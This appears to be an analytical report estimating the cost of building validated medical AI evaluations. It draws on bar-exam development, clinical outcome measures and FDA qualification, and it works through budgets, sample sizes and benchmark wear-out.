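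Exam bodies' accounts don't show what their exams cost to develop. NCBE spent $34.4 million in 2024 and took in $37.7 million, according to ProPublica's *National Conference Of Bar Examiners*, but these totals don't separate exam development from its other work, such as investigating applicants' characters. ProPublica also reports a 2020 filing, apparently from the National Board of Medical Examiners, that shows revenue of $148.0 million, again as a single total. Even a full breakdown would miss some of the cost, because volunteer lawyers, judges and academics draft NCBE's questions, according to its software supplier, Surpass.

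### Candidates pay

Exam bodies recover most of their costs through fees. NCBE's main income in 2014 came from its four exams and its investigations of applicants, according to The Bar Examiner's *President's Page* (2014).

California offered fee waivers as compensation after its February 2025 bar exam. Candidates used about 2,000 of them, worth $2.1 million, so the fee is roughly $1,050 per sitting. At that rate, the 4,231 people who took the February exam would have paid about $4.4 million in total. Kaplan's contract comes to $825,000 per exam, or $195 for each of those candidates, which is less than a fifth of the fee. Much of the rest pays for exam halls, proctors and graders.

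Candidates pay because they must pass the exam to get a licence to practise law in California. At $86 an hour, a new lawyer earns the fee back in about 12 hours, and the licence lasts for a career. Candidates also can't choose a cheaper exam or insist on a better one. The same $825,000 shared among 50 AI models would be $16,500 each, but AI developers are few and can influence the tester more easily than exam candidates can.

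Fees don't guarantee enough money to cover costs either. The State Bar of California's admissions fund was running a deficit by 2023. The State Bar raised its fees that year and still expected the fund to run out by the end of 2026.

### California tries to save money

To cut costs, the State Bar of California decided to let candidates sit the exam at home. It estimated in May 2024 that two exams would cost $4.4 million remotely, compared with $8.4 million in person. NCBE doesn't allow remote exams to use its questions, so California needed its own.

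Delays in signing Kaplan's contract left the State Bar six months to develop and check the questions. The contract didn't specify which topics the questions had to cover within each subject. When staff noticed gaps in coverage in October 2024, they asked ACS Ventures, their testing consultant, to fill them, and ACS drafted questions with generative AI. The State Bar used one subject expert where NCBE uses 14. It tried out 49 questions in November and put the best 35 on the exam. It did not try out the exam's other 165 questions, some of which it had reused from its exam for first-year law students.

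The California State Auditor reports that 40 of the 200 questions performed badly. On 23 of them, strong candidates did the same as weak ones or worse. Of the 29 AI-written questions, 45% performed badly, compared with about 16% of the other 171. The State Bar dropped 29 questions from scoring but kept 19 of the 40 flawed ones, partly because it needed them to cover the syllabus.

Expert review missed many of these faults. Panels of lawyers and academics had raised concerns about only 17 of the 29 dropped questions. The subject expert had seen 25 of them and, after making edits, approved them all. Twelve days before the exam, he identified six questions that might be legally wrong, but the State Bar had already printed the materials.

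Trying questions out wasn't enough either. Two of the six questions had been among the best performers in November, before the expert reviewed them. Review and trials catch different faults, so an evaluation builder needs to pay for both.

The exam saved no money. The auditor puts its cost at $5.1 million, although the listed expenses add up to $5.7 million, and refunds and fee waivers reduced revenue by at least $4 million more. Most of the damage came from software crashes and poor proctoring rather than bad questions. These failures led the State Bar to adjust the scoring, which raised the pass rate from about 36% to 65%.

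Better review would have been cheap by comparison. Two specialist readings of all 200 questions, at an assumed half an hour each, would have cost about $17,000, but the State Bar lacked the time. In April 2026 its own analysis concluded that adopting NCBE's new exam would be cheaper and less risky than the alternatives. Even a state with thousands of candidates may do better to share an exam than to write its own.

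The auditor did not consider using AI a mistake in itself, and newer results are more encouraging. In *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 to write personality tests. The tests measured most traits with satisfactory reliability and validity.

Older software that fills in templates already produces exam questions very quickly. *A suggestive approach for assessing item quality, usability and validity* (Falcão, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants wrote 25 questions by hand and then, after learning the template method, generated 9,496.

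But small changes in wording can make a question much harder. Westacott and colleagues generated four versions of each question, changing details they did not expect to matter. For 21 of the 46 questions they analysed, the share of students answering correctly differed by at least 15 percentage points between versions. In one question about diagnosing a lung disease, more students wrongly ordered a CT scan when the patient had lost two kilograms. Different medical schools took different versions, which may explain part of the variation. Still, cheap drafting doesn't remove the need for trials, and it may increase their total cost by producing more questions to try.

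### Where the comparison breaks down

Exam bodies can try questions out on thousands of people, but only a few dozen distinct AI models are usually available. Desai and colleagues ran 53 in a large comparison of benchmarks. With 53 independent test-takers, a discrimination index has a margin of error of about 0.27, which is too wide to tell whether a question meets CLEAR's minimum of 0.10. With California's 4,231 candidates, the margin is about 0.03.

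Many models also share training data or a developer, so they are not independent. Running one model a thousand times measures that model better but doesn't add test-takers.

An evaluation builder could test the questions on professionals instead. CLEAR considers item statistics only marginally meaningful with fewer than 100 candidates. Paying 100 professionals $86 an hour to spend two minutes on each question would cost about $290 a question, or $570,000 for a bank of 2,000. The results would expose wrong answer keys and confusing wording, but they would measure how hard the questions are for people rather than for models. A builder who gives every model the same questions, though, doesn't need equating until some questions need replacing.

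Pass marks are harder to transfer to AI evaluations. The Angoff method relies on judges knowing what barely competent candidates are like, and judges know far less about how a language model fails. Even with human candidates, judges can misjudge what will be confusing. In Westacott's study, student results varied by 10 percentage points on average across the four versions of each question, while the judges' estimates varied by only three.

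A pass mark also depends on many assumptions about the person who reaches it. State boards require accountants to have specific education and experience as well as a passing score, so the exam doesn't have to establish everything a competent accountant can do. A model that passes has met only one of these requirements. In medicine, a model might answer difficult questions about drug interactions but fail to ask a patient about an obvious missing detail, a mistake few trained doctors would make.

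Separate pass marks for each subject would help with such uneven abilities. The accountancy exam works this way because its content committee believed strength in one area could not make up for ignorance in another. CLEAR prefers to add up the scores from different types of test, since a combined score is more reliable. For a model that may be excellent at diagnosis and dangerous at triage, the accountants' approach seems safer. It also costs more, because every subject needs enough questions to support its own pass mark.

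Finally, the price of a licensing exam doesn't necessarily include evidence of how people perform after they pass. CLEAR considers an exam's content valid if it is based on a job analysis. Business schools can also compare admission test scores with later performance because they record students' grades anyway, whereas hospitals have no equally convenient record of the patients a chatbot has harmed. Rudner describes 273 studies covering 41,338 students, in which GMAT scores combined with undergraduate grades had an average correlation of 0.53 with first-year results.

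## What clinical trial outcome measures cost to develop

Bodies that license doctors and lawyers seldom learn what happens to the patients and clients of the people who pass, but drug companies have to show how their medicines affect patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge a medicine's benefit by how patients "feel, function, and survive" (Coons, 2013, *The Patient-Reported Outcome (PRO) Consortium*), so a company needs a measure of feeling and functioning that the FDA will accept. Developing one costs roughly $1 million to $3 million in today's prices, and official approval of the measure has taken about six years on average. The trial that uses the measure is a separate and usually much larger expense.

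### Endpoints and instruments

An endpoint is the result that a trial compares between its groups, such as the share of patients who die or the average change in a symptom score. The primary endpoint determines whether the trial succeeds. Secondary endpoints add supporting detail, and exploratory ones mostly suggest what to study next.

In a heart failure trial, researchers might count deaths, test the blood for a protein that rises when the heart is under strain, and ask patients how breathless they have been. Measuring breathlessness requires a clinical outcome assessment, a tool for measuring how a patient feels or functions. *Recommendations for the use of clinical outcome assessments in rare disease drug* (Aiyegbusi, McCorry and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four types, according to whether a clinician, a carer or the patient reports the result, or the patient performs a set task.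 A tool that records patients' own answers, without anyone interpreting them, is a patient-reported outcome instrument, usually a questionnaire or diary.

The questions in a patient questionnaire are easy to write, but it is expensive to show that patients understand them, that they cover the symptoms patients care about, and that the score changes when a patient's condition does.

### The price of the measure and the price of the trial

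In 2011 the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit that the University of Arizona and the FDA created to improve drug development, estimated the total cost of developing a new patient-reported instrument at $725,000 to $2,150,000. *Incorporating development of a patient-reported outcome instrument in a clinical drug development* (Wiklund, Anatchkova and colleagues, 2016) cites this estimate and reports that its own project's initial budget fell within the range. US consumer prices have risen by about 45% since 2011, so the range would now be about $1.05 million to $3.1 million. These figures are not audited costs, but no newer estimate seems to have replaced them.

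*Development of a conceptual model and patient-reported outcome measures for assessing symptoms* describes a ten-question heart failure diary. At C-Path's 2011 prices, an instrument of that length would cost $72,500 to $215,000 per question, compared with just over $2,500 per task in Mercor's APEX benchmark. A question about breathlessness takes minutes to draft, so nearly all the money must go on evidence that the answers are meaningful. The cost of that evidence doesn't depend much on the number of questions, so cost per accepted item is a poor guide to what these instruments cost.

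Trials cost far more. Published medians for a single phase III trial, the large late-stage kind that regulators rely on, range from $19 million to $200 million, according to *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations*. These figures exclude failed drugs and the cost of capital. The $19 million estimate covers drugs approved in 2015 and 2016, and *From Signal to Certainty* still used it in July 2026. That article also gives $5.9 million for trials with 100 patients or fewer and $77.2 million for trials with more than 1,000.

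Publicly funded trials can be cheaper. *Association of National Cancer Institute–Sponsored Clinical Trial Network Group Studies With Guideline* estimates that the US government spent $1.36 billion on 182 cancer trials, or $7.5 million per completed trial in 2017 dollars. The estimate counts only federal money, so the full cost may have been higher.

C-Path's cost range is 4% to 11% of the cost of a $19 million trial. A drug company that is paying for the trial anyway can treat the instrument as a modest added cost. Builders of AI evaluations usually have no trial to attach it to, so both the instrument and the trial would be new spending for them.

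### Two questionnaires for heart failure

Wiklund and colleagues explain step by step how they developed questionnaires for trials of omecamtiv mecarbil, a drug that makes the heart contract more strongly. Several of them worked for Amgen and Cytokinetics, which were developing the drug.

The team first reviewed the existing heart failure questionnaires and concluded that none fully met the FDA's 2009 guidance, mainly because their documentation of content validity had gaps. It decided to write two new ones, a symptom diary and a scale measuring how symptoms affect daily life.

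Interviewers held three focus groups and six individual interviews with 19 patients in total to find out what to ask. Shortness of breath was mentioned by 74% of them, tiredness by 58% and trouble sleeping by 21%. The interviewers continued until they heard no new symptoms, which researchers call saturation. The team drafted questions from these conversations and tested them on 18 patients to see whether they understood the wording. Most questions needed no change, but the team split two that each covered two activities, such as lifting and carrying, and reworded some others.

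The FDA then suggested a second round with more women, more African Americans and more patients with the most severe form of the disease. Fifteen more patients gave concept interviews and ten more tested the wording. They raised nothing new, and the team left both questionnaires as they were. The extra round added to the cost, though Wiklund and colleagues don't say by how much. It also helped delay work the team had expected to finish by 2013.

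That money was useful because only four of the first 19 patients were women. If one woman in five would have mentioned a symptom that men don't get, there was a 41% chance that none of the four would mention it. The second round raised the number of women to 15, which cut that chance to less than 4%. It helped less with the most severely affected patients, who were hard to find outside specialist hospitals. Each round of concept interviews included only two of them.

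The interviews were probably a small part of the total cost. Suppose each participant took 20 hours of professional time, which is a guess, at the $86 an hour that Mercor advertises. The 25 people in the second round would then have cost $43,000, and all 62 participants about $107,000, excluding payments to patients and hospitals. Even the larger sum is well below C-Path's lowest figure. Statistical validation, translation, software, ethics reviews and the file for the regulator presumably account for much of the rest.

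AI test developers could afford interviews on this scale, but the benchmarks described earlier rely mostly on professionals to decide what a good answer contains. Patients who have asked a chatbot about an emergency could say what they left out of their first message and whether they took "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" to mean it was safe to wait, which can't be learned from an answer key written by three physicians.

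The team did save money on the next step by including both questionnaires in a phase 2 trial of the drug, which provided statistics on each question without a separate study. Exam bodies similarly try out new questions on paying candidates.

In the drug's phase III trial, however, the researchers used an older instrument, the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, for the patient-reported secondary endpoint, according to *Omecamtiv Mecarbil in the treatment of heart failure*. John Spertus, who had helped create that questionnaire in 2000, co-wrote the paper about the new ones. The ten-question diary came from another project, in which researchers interviewed 26 patients about their symptoms and 28 about the wording. Heart failure therefore has at least three sets of questionnaires that largely overlap.

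### Six years to official approval

The FDA runs a voluntary programme for approving measures, called qualification. According to FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs*, companies can generally use a qualified measure without the agency reconsidering whether it is suitable, but only within a stated context of use. For example, the FDA qualified one lung cancer questionnaire for adults with stage IIIB or IV non-small-cell disease. Likewise, a test of the advice an AI gives adults about their own symptoms would need further evidence before anyone used it to judge advice to parents about a baby.

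Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) report in *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* that the FDA had qualified only seven of the 86 measures it listed in October 2024. Qualification took six years on average. The FDA approved all seven only for exploratory use, and none had served as a primary endpoint. The agency had used three of them to help assess a total of 11 medicines.

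Most of the authors work for Genentech, a drug company that would benefit from quicker and more predictable reviews, but their counts come from public records. The six-year average may be too low because it leaves out measures that are still pending. The FDA had not qualified any measure submitted since Congress put the programme into law in December 2016.

FDA review explains only part of the delay. Its three stages took an average of 3.6, 8.4 and 12.5 months, and checking that submissions were complete added about 3.5 months in total. At those averages, a measure would spend about 28 months with the agency, and meeting every review target would save less than six of them. The averages come mostly from measures that haven't finished the process, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers spend much of the six years gathering evidence.

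An early case fits this explanation. Brookings' *Enhancing the Development and Use of Patient-Reported Outcomes in Drug Development* (2014) summarises a workshop held with the FDA, where participants discussed a diary for flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Its developers needed two years to create it and another six to collect enough clinical evidence for qualification. Drug companies pay user fees towards reviews of new medicines, but submitting a measure for qualification is free, so the burden on developers is mostly collecting evidence and waiting.

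The pace has not picked up much since. By 1 January 2026, FDA had qualified eight measures in total, one of them in the previous 12 months, and 67 more were still in development (FDA, 2026).

Companies can also ask the FDA to accept a measure for a single drug without having the measure qualified. Aiyegbusi and colleagues give the example of Brineura, a treatment for a rare inherited brain disease. US and European regulators approved it based on a rating scale that was not among the seven qualified measures.

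AI regulators would probably do better to start with this narrower kind of acceptance. A six-year qualification process that began when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 would finish in November 2028. A regulator could accept a test for one product and one decision much sooner, then use what it learned to decide whether to approve the test for wider use.

### Sharing the bill

The FDA encourages companies to develop measures jointly, because an organisation often can't afford to develop one alone. C-Path set up a consortium for this purpose in late 2008. C-Path's *Patient Reported Outcomes* (2012) lists sharing costs and avoiding several instruments for the same purpose among the consortium's goals. The consortium had 26 member companies in 2013, and C-Path drew its funding from their fees, government and foundation grants, and private philanthropy. C-Path's *PRO Consortium Measures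 and Licensing* says the resulting measures are meant to be publicly available for use in trials.

This arrangement has become common. Public-private partnerships submitted 37 (43%) of the 86 measures that Yang and colleagues counted. C-Path alone submitted 19, and it was responsible for four of the seven measures that the FDA had qualified. The table shows how many companies belonged to each of those four projects in 2013, how long qualification took, and what each company would have paid if they had split C-Path's upper estimate equally. Their actual contributions may have been quite different.

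| Disease | Companies | Years to qualify | Equal share of $2.15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irritable bowel syndrome | 3 | 5.6 | $717,000 |
| Lung cancer | 6 | 6.7 | $358,000 |
| Depression | 8 | 7.2 | $269,000 |
| Asthma | 11 | 8.4 | $195,000 |

Across the four projects, qualification took longer when more companies took part. This is weak evidence that adding companies slows qualification, because four projects would fall in this order by chance about one time in 24 and the diseases differ in other ways. But the link is plausible, since participants in the Brookings workshop said that negotiating contracts took time and that the consortium's members sometimes had divergent interests.

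By October 2024, none of these four measures had supported the approval of a medicine, so sharing the cost did not guarantee that anyone would use the result. The Kansas City questionnaire, the most widely used of the seven, had been in use for years before it was qualified. AI developers who jointly pay for a test could also end up with one that no one uses, so they should probably find a regulator or a group of hospitals willing to rely on the scores before they spend the money.

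### What an outcome study adds

Even with a good questionnaire to measure how patients feel, only a trial can show whether the treatment made the difference. Omecamtiv mecarbil also shows that promising intermediate results are not enough. In phase 2, patients on the drug pumped more blood with each heartbeat and had lower levels of the protein that signals heart strain. Researchers then gave the drug or a placebo to more than 8,000 patients for a median of 21 months. *Myosin modulators* reports that 37% of those on the drug died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart failure event such as a hospital admission, compared with 39.1% on the placebo. Deaths did not differ significantly. According to *Advances in Diagnosis and Treatment of Acute and Chronic Heart Failure*, pooled trials also found no significant effect on patients' own reports of their quality of life.

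A benchmark score is like those phase 2 heart measurements. It may well go up when a model becomes more useful to patients, but someone has to check how much the patients' health improves as a result.

The closest AI example discussed so far is the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, which had 1,298 participants and appears to have no published cost. If each participant spent half an hour on it and received $15 an hour, payments to participants would have totalled about $10,000, excluding researchers' time. That is far less than a drug trial costs, partly because the participants were not ill. They worked through invented scenarios, so the trial could measure their decisions but not harm.

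Measuring harm takes many more people, because serious harm is rare. Suppose 2% of patients come to harm without a chatbot, and the developer hopes to show that its chatbot cuts this to 1%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 2,300 people in each group. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, it needs about 23,500 in each.

An AI trial might recruit people online and follow them through messages and medical records, which would avoid most of the clinic visits that make drug trials expensive. At an assumed $100 to $500 per participant, the smaller trial would cost about $460,000 to $2.3 million and the larger one $4.7 million to $23.5 million. Even with cheap recruitment, the trial for the rarer harm would therefore cost close to what an ordinary drug trial does.

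A trial of this kind shows whether the chatbot helps or harms people. To show that a benchmark predicts harm, researchers would also have to compare several models with different scores, or match individual answers to what happened to the patients who received them. Comparing three models would require three groups of patients plus a control group, and with so few models, even a perfect correlation between scores and outcomes could easily be a coincidence. Matching individual answers is therefore probably the better use of the money.

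### Where the comparison breaks down

Diseases change slowly, so a questionnaire about their symptoms can stay useful for decades. Heart failure made people breathless and tired in 2000, when the Kansas City questionnaire appeared, and it still did in 2023, when the FDA approved another drug with results from that questionnaire on its label. If the questionnaire had cost $2.15 million, that would be about $93,000 a year over those 23 years. An AI test that cost the same but lasted only two years would cost more than $1 million a year.

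AI models also change much faster than drugs. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its trial, so doctors can still rely on the result. A developer may replace a model within months, as happened with the models in Bean's trial. Developers can also train a model on a published benchmark, a problem that questionnaires in drug trials don't have.

The trial result expires, but some of the investment should last longer. The criterion for whether a stroke patient reached hospital in time is the same whichever model gave the advice, and so are the symptoms that patients find hard to describe. A well-tested measure of such outcomes could be used for many models, just as one questionnaire has been used for many heart drugs. Builders should therefore keep the measure separate from any particular model and budget for using it again.

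## A worked estimate for a validated medical evaluation

A 500-case medical test with a rubric for every case, a checked grader, a human baseline and a pass mark would cost about $1.87 million. Writing and reviewing the cases accounts for only 40% of that. The total leaves out any study of whether the scores predict what happens to patients, and it depends on several guesses, mainly how long a doctor needs to write a case.

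The test would inform a decision on whether to release a chatbot that advises adults at home on new symptoms. Five hundred cases is a realistic size. Three of the five medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* (2026) uses to compare models have 100, 312 and 525 cases.

### What one accepted case costs

The cost of an accepted case is

w × (h + r × t) ÷ a

where w is a doctor's hourly pay, h is the hours needed to write a draft, r is the number of reviews, t is the hours per review and a is the share of drafts accepted. Dividing by a spreads the cost of the rejected drafts over the accepted ones.

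If doctors are paid $150 an hour, each draft takes four hours to write and two one-hour reviews, and 60% of drafts are accepted, then each accepted case takes ten hours of doctors' time and costs $150 × 6 ÷ 0.6 = $1,500. Getting 500 accepted cases takes about 833 drafts, 5,000 hours and $750,000.

Doctors' pay is the best supported of these inputs. Mercor's *Medical Expert*, an advertisement for US doctors to help develop and test medical AI, offers $130 to $180 an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* reports that the median US doctor earned $132.66 an hour in May 2025. Emergency physicians earned about $161 an hour and family doctors about $117, assuming a 2,080-hour year. Specialists can cost more. Mercor's *Disease-Area Clinician* offers $150 to $230 an hour for writing and critiquing rubrics.

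Four hours of writing is an assumption and may be low. PLawBench's legal experts took three hours per question. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 to 20 hours per task, but its tasks call for multi-page reports in science and business, and the time includes grading three models' answers.

The closest medical comparison is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians spent about eight hours writing an easy case, 12 on a medium one and 16 on a hard one, or about 12 on average. Reviewers spent another two to four hours on each case. These hours are hard to reconcile with the cost of about 1.6 million yuan. Spread over 35,000 to 40,000 hours, that is 40 to 46 yuan an hour, or about $6 at an assumed seven yuan to the dollar. Either the physicians accepted very low pay or the hours are overstated. Each case also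 has 30 criteria, about three times HealthBench's average, so four hours may be enough for a shorter rubric.

*ResidencyRL* (2026) is a precedent for two reviews: it put 300 cancer cases through two independent rounds of review, with different clinicians writing, labelling and reviewing them. An hour per review is an assumption, at the low end of what Zheng's team reports. Reviewers need time to suggest fixes as well as spot faults, since ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the draft criteria as needing improvement.

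The 60% acceptance rate is also an assumption. Mercor accepted two-thirds of the prompts its experts started for APEX. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians reviewed 110 cases from an automated pipeline and kept 50, or 45%. Each rejection wasted a reviewer's time but not an author's. If two doctors spent an hour each on every draft from such a pipeline and kept 45%, an accepted case would cost $660 instead of $1,500. Editing would use up some of that saving, because the physicians changed 24 of the 50 cases they kept. Machine-written cases might also share the blind spots of the models they are supposed to test.

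### The itemised budget

| Item | Calculation | Cost | Sourced inputs | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | 5,000 hours × $150 | $750,000 | pay, number of reviews | 500 cases, writing time, review time, acceptance rate |
| Grader check | 500 cases × 3 answers × 3 physicians × 15 minutes | $168,750 | pay | all quantities |
| Human baseline | 500 cases × 3 physicians × 30 minutes | $112,500 | pay | all quantities |
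| Pass-mark panel | 15 experts × 16 hours | $36,000 | pay | all quantities |
| Permanent staff | 4 staff-years × $200,000 | $800,000 | none | all |
| **Total** | | **$1,867,250** | | |

The grader check has a generous budget of 4,500 physician gradings, whereas Hisada and colleagues had two physicians grade one answer to each of 77 cases. Checking 100 cases instead of 500 would save $135,000 and still show roughly how often the automated grader agrees with doctors. But the full check would also have three physicians apply every rubric to real answers, which is a good way to find contradictory or unfinished criteria like those in HealthBench.

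A builder can also save money by using existing physician scores to choose an automated grader. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) assembled 9,217 such scores, mostly from seven earlier studies, and released them publicly. The builder would then need a smaller check of the grader on the new test.

Comparing answers in pairs may be cheaper than scoring them against a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,100 judgements from practising lawyers on legal work that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Pairwise comparisons took less than half as long as rubric scoring and recovered the intended order much better. The lawyers' time was worth about $48,500, or $16 a judgement, compared with $37.50 for each grading in the medical budget. But a comparison shows only which answer is better, so it can't rule out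 that both are dangerous.

For the human baseline, three physicians answer each case, which produces 1,500 answers that need grading. An automated grader could grade them once it has passed its check. Paying one physician to spend 15 minutes grading each answer would add $56,250.

Physicians may score poorly on a long rubric. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases, the answers met only 34% of the criteria on average, while the 11 models they tested met between 40% and 52%. The comparison is rough because physicians graded the physicians' answers and GPT-5.1 graded the models'. A physician who writes a short, correct answer will also miss many criteria on a list of 30. A builder should therefore tell the baseline physicians how complete an answer the test expects, or the result will partly measure how much they chose to write.

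The Chinese team used this baseline to set its threshold at 10 of the 30 criteria. Doing the same would save the $36,000 for a panel, but the team warns that the threshold is not a universal standard of clinical safety. A panel can decide that some mistakes are unacceptable even if many doctors make them. In sixteen hours, each panellist would have just under two minutes for each of the 500 cases, too little to study the rubrics. The panel could instead spend nearly ten minutes on each of 100 representative cases.

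The staff would define the test's use, recruit doctors, write software, analyse results and keep the cases secret. Their cost is the largest item in the budget, at 43% of the total, and the one with the least evidence behind it. If two staff-years were enough, the total would fall to about $1.47 million.

Computing barely affects the total. Hisada and colleagues spent about $60 on commercial models, including a comparison of automated graders, and used about 50 hours on their own graphics processors. Omitting patient interviews matters more. Interviews on the scale of the heart failure project would add roughly $107,000, or 6%, and would show whether the cases resemble what patients say when frightened or in pain.

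### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. Pay affects every expert's work, while the other changes affect only writing and review.

| Change | Cost per accepted case | Total for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $1,500 | $1.87 million |
| Pay of $130 an hour | $1,300 | $1.72 million |
| Pay of $230 an hour | $2,300 | $2.44 million |
| 80% of drafts accepted | $1,125 | $1.68 million |
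| 45% of drafts accepted | $2,000 | $2.12 million |
| One review | $1,250 | $1.74 million |
| Five reviews | $2,250 | $2.24 million |
| Three hours to write a draft | $1,250 | $1.74 million |
| Twelve hours to write a draft | $3,500 | $2.87 million |

Writing time affects the cost most. The 12-hour row may exaggerate it, because the Chinese hours could already include work on rejected drafts. If so, an accepted case would take about 15 hours in total and cost $2,230, and the whole test would cost $2.23 million.

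Dropping one review per case saves $125,000, or 7% of the total. That is too little to justify leaving each case with a single reviewer when the test could clear a dangerous product. The total would be $5.6 million if every assumption in the table took its most expensive value, and $1.4 million if every assumption took its cheapest. Staff would account for more than half of the lower figure.

### How the stakes set the number of cases

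For an average score, 500 cases are usually enough. If a model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 1,500 more cases at $1,500 each would cost $2.25 million. Few buyers would pay that to learn whether a score is 80% or 82%.

Scores on part of the test are much less certain. If 50 of the 500 cases are emergencies and the model gets 80% of those right, the margin of error is 11 points.

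Detecting rare failures requires far more cases. If a model fails in a share p of cases, its chance of passing n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for n gives roughly 3 ÷ p. So if a test finds no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

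| Highest failure rate the test must rule out | Cases needed, with no failures | Writing and review at $1,500 a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $450,000 |
| 1 in 167 | 500 | $750,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $4.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $45 million |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number for 1 in 1,000 as 2,995.

Even a good model could fail a 3,000-case test. A model that fails only once in 10,000 cases would have a 26% chance of failing at least once and missing the standard. Allowing one failure would cut that risk to about 8%, but the test would then need about 4,750 cases to support the same claim, at a cost of $7.1 million. Comparing models is also expensive. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 cases per model. Both models could answer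 the same cases, but writing them would cost $5.5 million.

Rewording existing cases to reach 3,000 adds less information than writing new ones, because a model that misjudges one description of asthma will probably misjudge a reworded one. The standard correction that Kaur describes divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on them. With ten versions of 300 scenarios, the 3,000 cases are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about 550 if it is 0.5, which is only slightly more than the original test.

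Testing only the dangerous cases costs less. Suppose 5% of real conversations involve an emergency, and the only failure that counts is missing one. To keep such failures below 1 in 1,000 conversations, the chatbot has to miss fewer than 2% of emergencies. A test of 150 emergency cases with no misses can show this, and it costs $225,000 instead of $4.5 million. But the developer needs good evidence for the 5% figure. If emergencies actually make up 10% of conversations, the same result rules out only failure rates above 1 in 500.

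*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to much rarer failures, sampling most heavily where models tend to go wrong. It calculates that precisely measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take ten million ordinary samples. At $1,500 each, they would cost $15 billion. Nobody will certify a medical chatbot to that standard with cases written by doctors, so at some point the evidence has to come from monitoring real use.

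### Three totals

| Kind of test | What the money buys | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written only | writing and reviewing 500 cases | $750,000 |
| Exam-grade | the same, plus the grader check, baseline, pass mark and staff | $1.87 million |
| With an outcome study | the exam-grade test, plus a trial of about 4,600 people | $2.3–4.2 million |

The expert-written test costs $1,500 per case, while APEX costs over $2,500 per task, probably because of its overheads and long source documents. CUAD's contracts cost $910 to $1,820 each if its annotators' time is valued at the same $150 an hour as the expert-written test's, so the two estimates agree fairly well. JHealthBench-L cost about a twentieth as much per case as the expert-written test because its physicians spent a tenth as long on each case and were paid half as much per hour.

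The exam-grade test costs about $3,730 per case, near the top of Rudner's range of $2,250 to $3,750 per exam question in 2026 prices. The cost per case is this high mainly because the test is small. A 2,000-case version with the same panel and staff would cost about $2,480 per case.

The label "exam-grade" is still generous. Three physicians per case can expose a wrong answer key, but they are too few to provide the statistics that exam bodies get from their candidates. If 100 physicians, roughly CLEAR's minimum for such statistics, each spent half an hour on each of the 500 cases, the work would cost $3.75 million, twice the rest of the budget. A builder of medical AI tests probably has to do without these statistics.

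The $1.87 million estimate also falls within C-Path's range for a patient questionnaire, about $1.05 million to $3.1 million in today's prices. That is mostly a coincidence, because a questionnaire's cost is nearly all validation, while 40% of the AI test's cost is writing and reviewing cases.

The outcome study in the table is the trial for detecting a fall in patient harm from 2% to 1%, at $100 to $500 per participant. The larger trial, for harm ten times rarer, would raise the total to between $6.6 million and $25.4 million. The upper end exceeds the $19 million median for a late-stage drug trial. Before spending millions on measuring harm, a developer could run a much cheaper trial of users' decisions, like the one by Bean and colleagues, to see whether people act on good advice.

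None of these totals includes annual renewal.

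## How fast an evaluation wears out, and what it costs to keep it working

Test cases lose value as models improve (saturation) and as the cases leak into training data (contamination). Both are forms of depreciation, because the builder has to keep buying new cases to get the same information. The 500 cases in the medical test cost $750,000 to write and review, so if they last two years, replacing them costs $375,000 a year. Running the test on a new model costs far less, unless the model works as an agent or doctors grade its answers.

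### How improving models use up a test

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this depreciation with a few equations. A system's score s differs from its true quality q:

s = q + ξ + ε ÷ B

Here ξ is a systematic bias, such as the boost from contamination; ε is random noise; and B is the benchmark's validity. The paper's first proposition is that scores become noisier as B falls. This is true almost by definition, because B only divides the noise term in the equation.

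B is a weighted sum of how well each item tells the leading models apart, which for one item is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z runs from 0 to 1 according to how far the item has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals ability. An item that every model gets right can't show which model is better, and neither can one that every model gets wrong.

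Esposito and Zhang don't specify φ, but exam statisticians use a measure with the same shape, called item information. It is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. That product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%.

Suppose the leading models start with even odds of getting each of the 500 medical cases right, for a total of 125. A year later, they get 400 right 99% of the time and still have even odds on the other 100. The total has fallen to 29, as much as 116 fresh cases would provide. The 100 hard cases supply 86% of that total. This illustrates the second proposition, that the useful signal concentrates in the hardest items as models improve.

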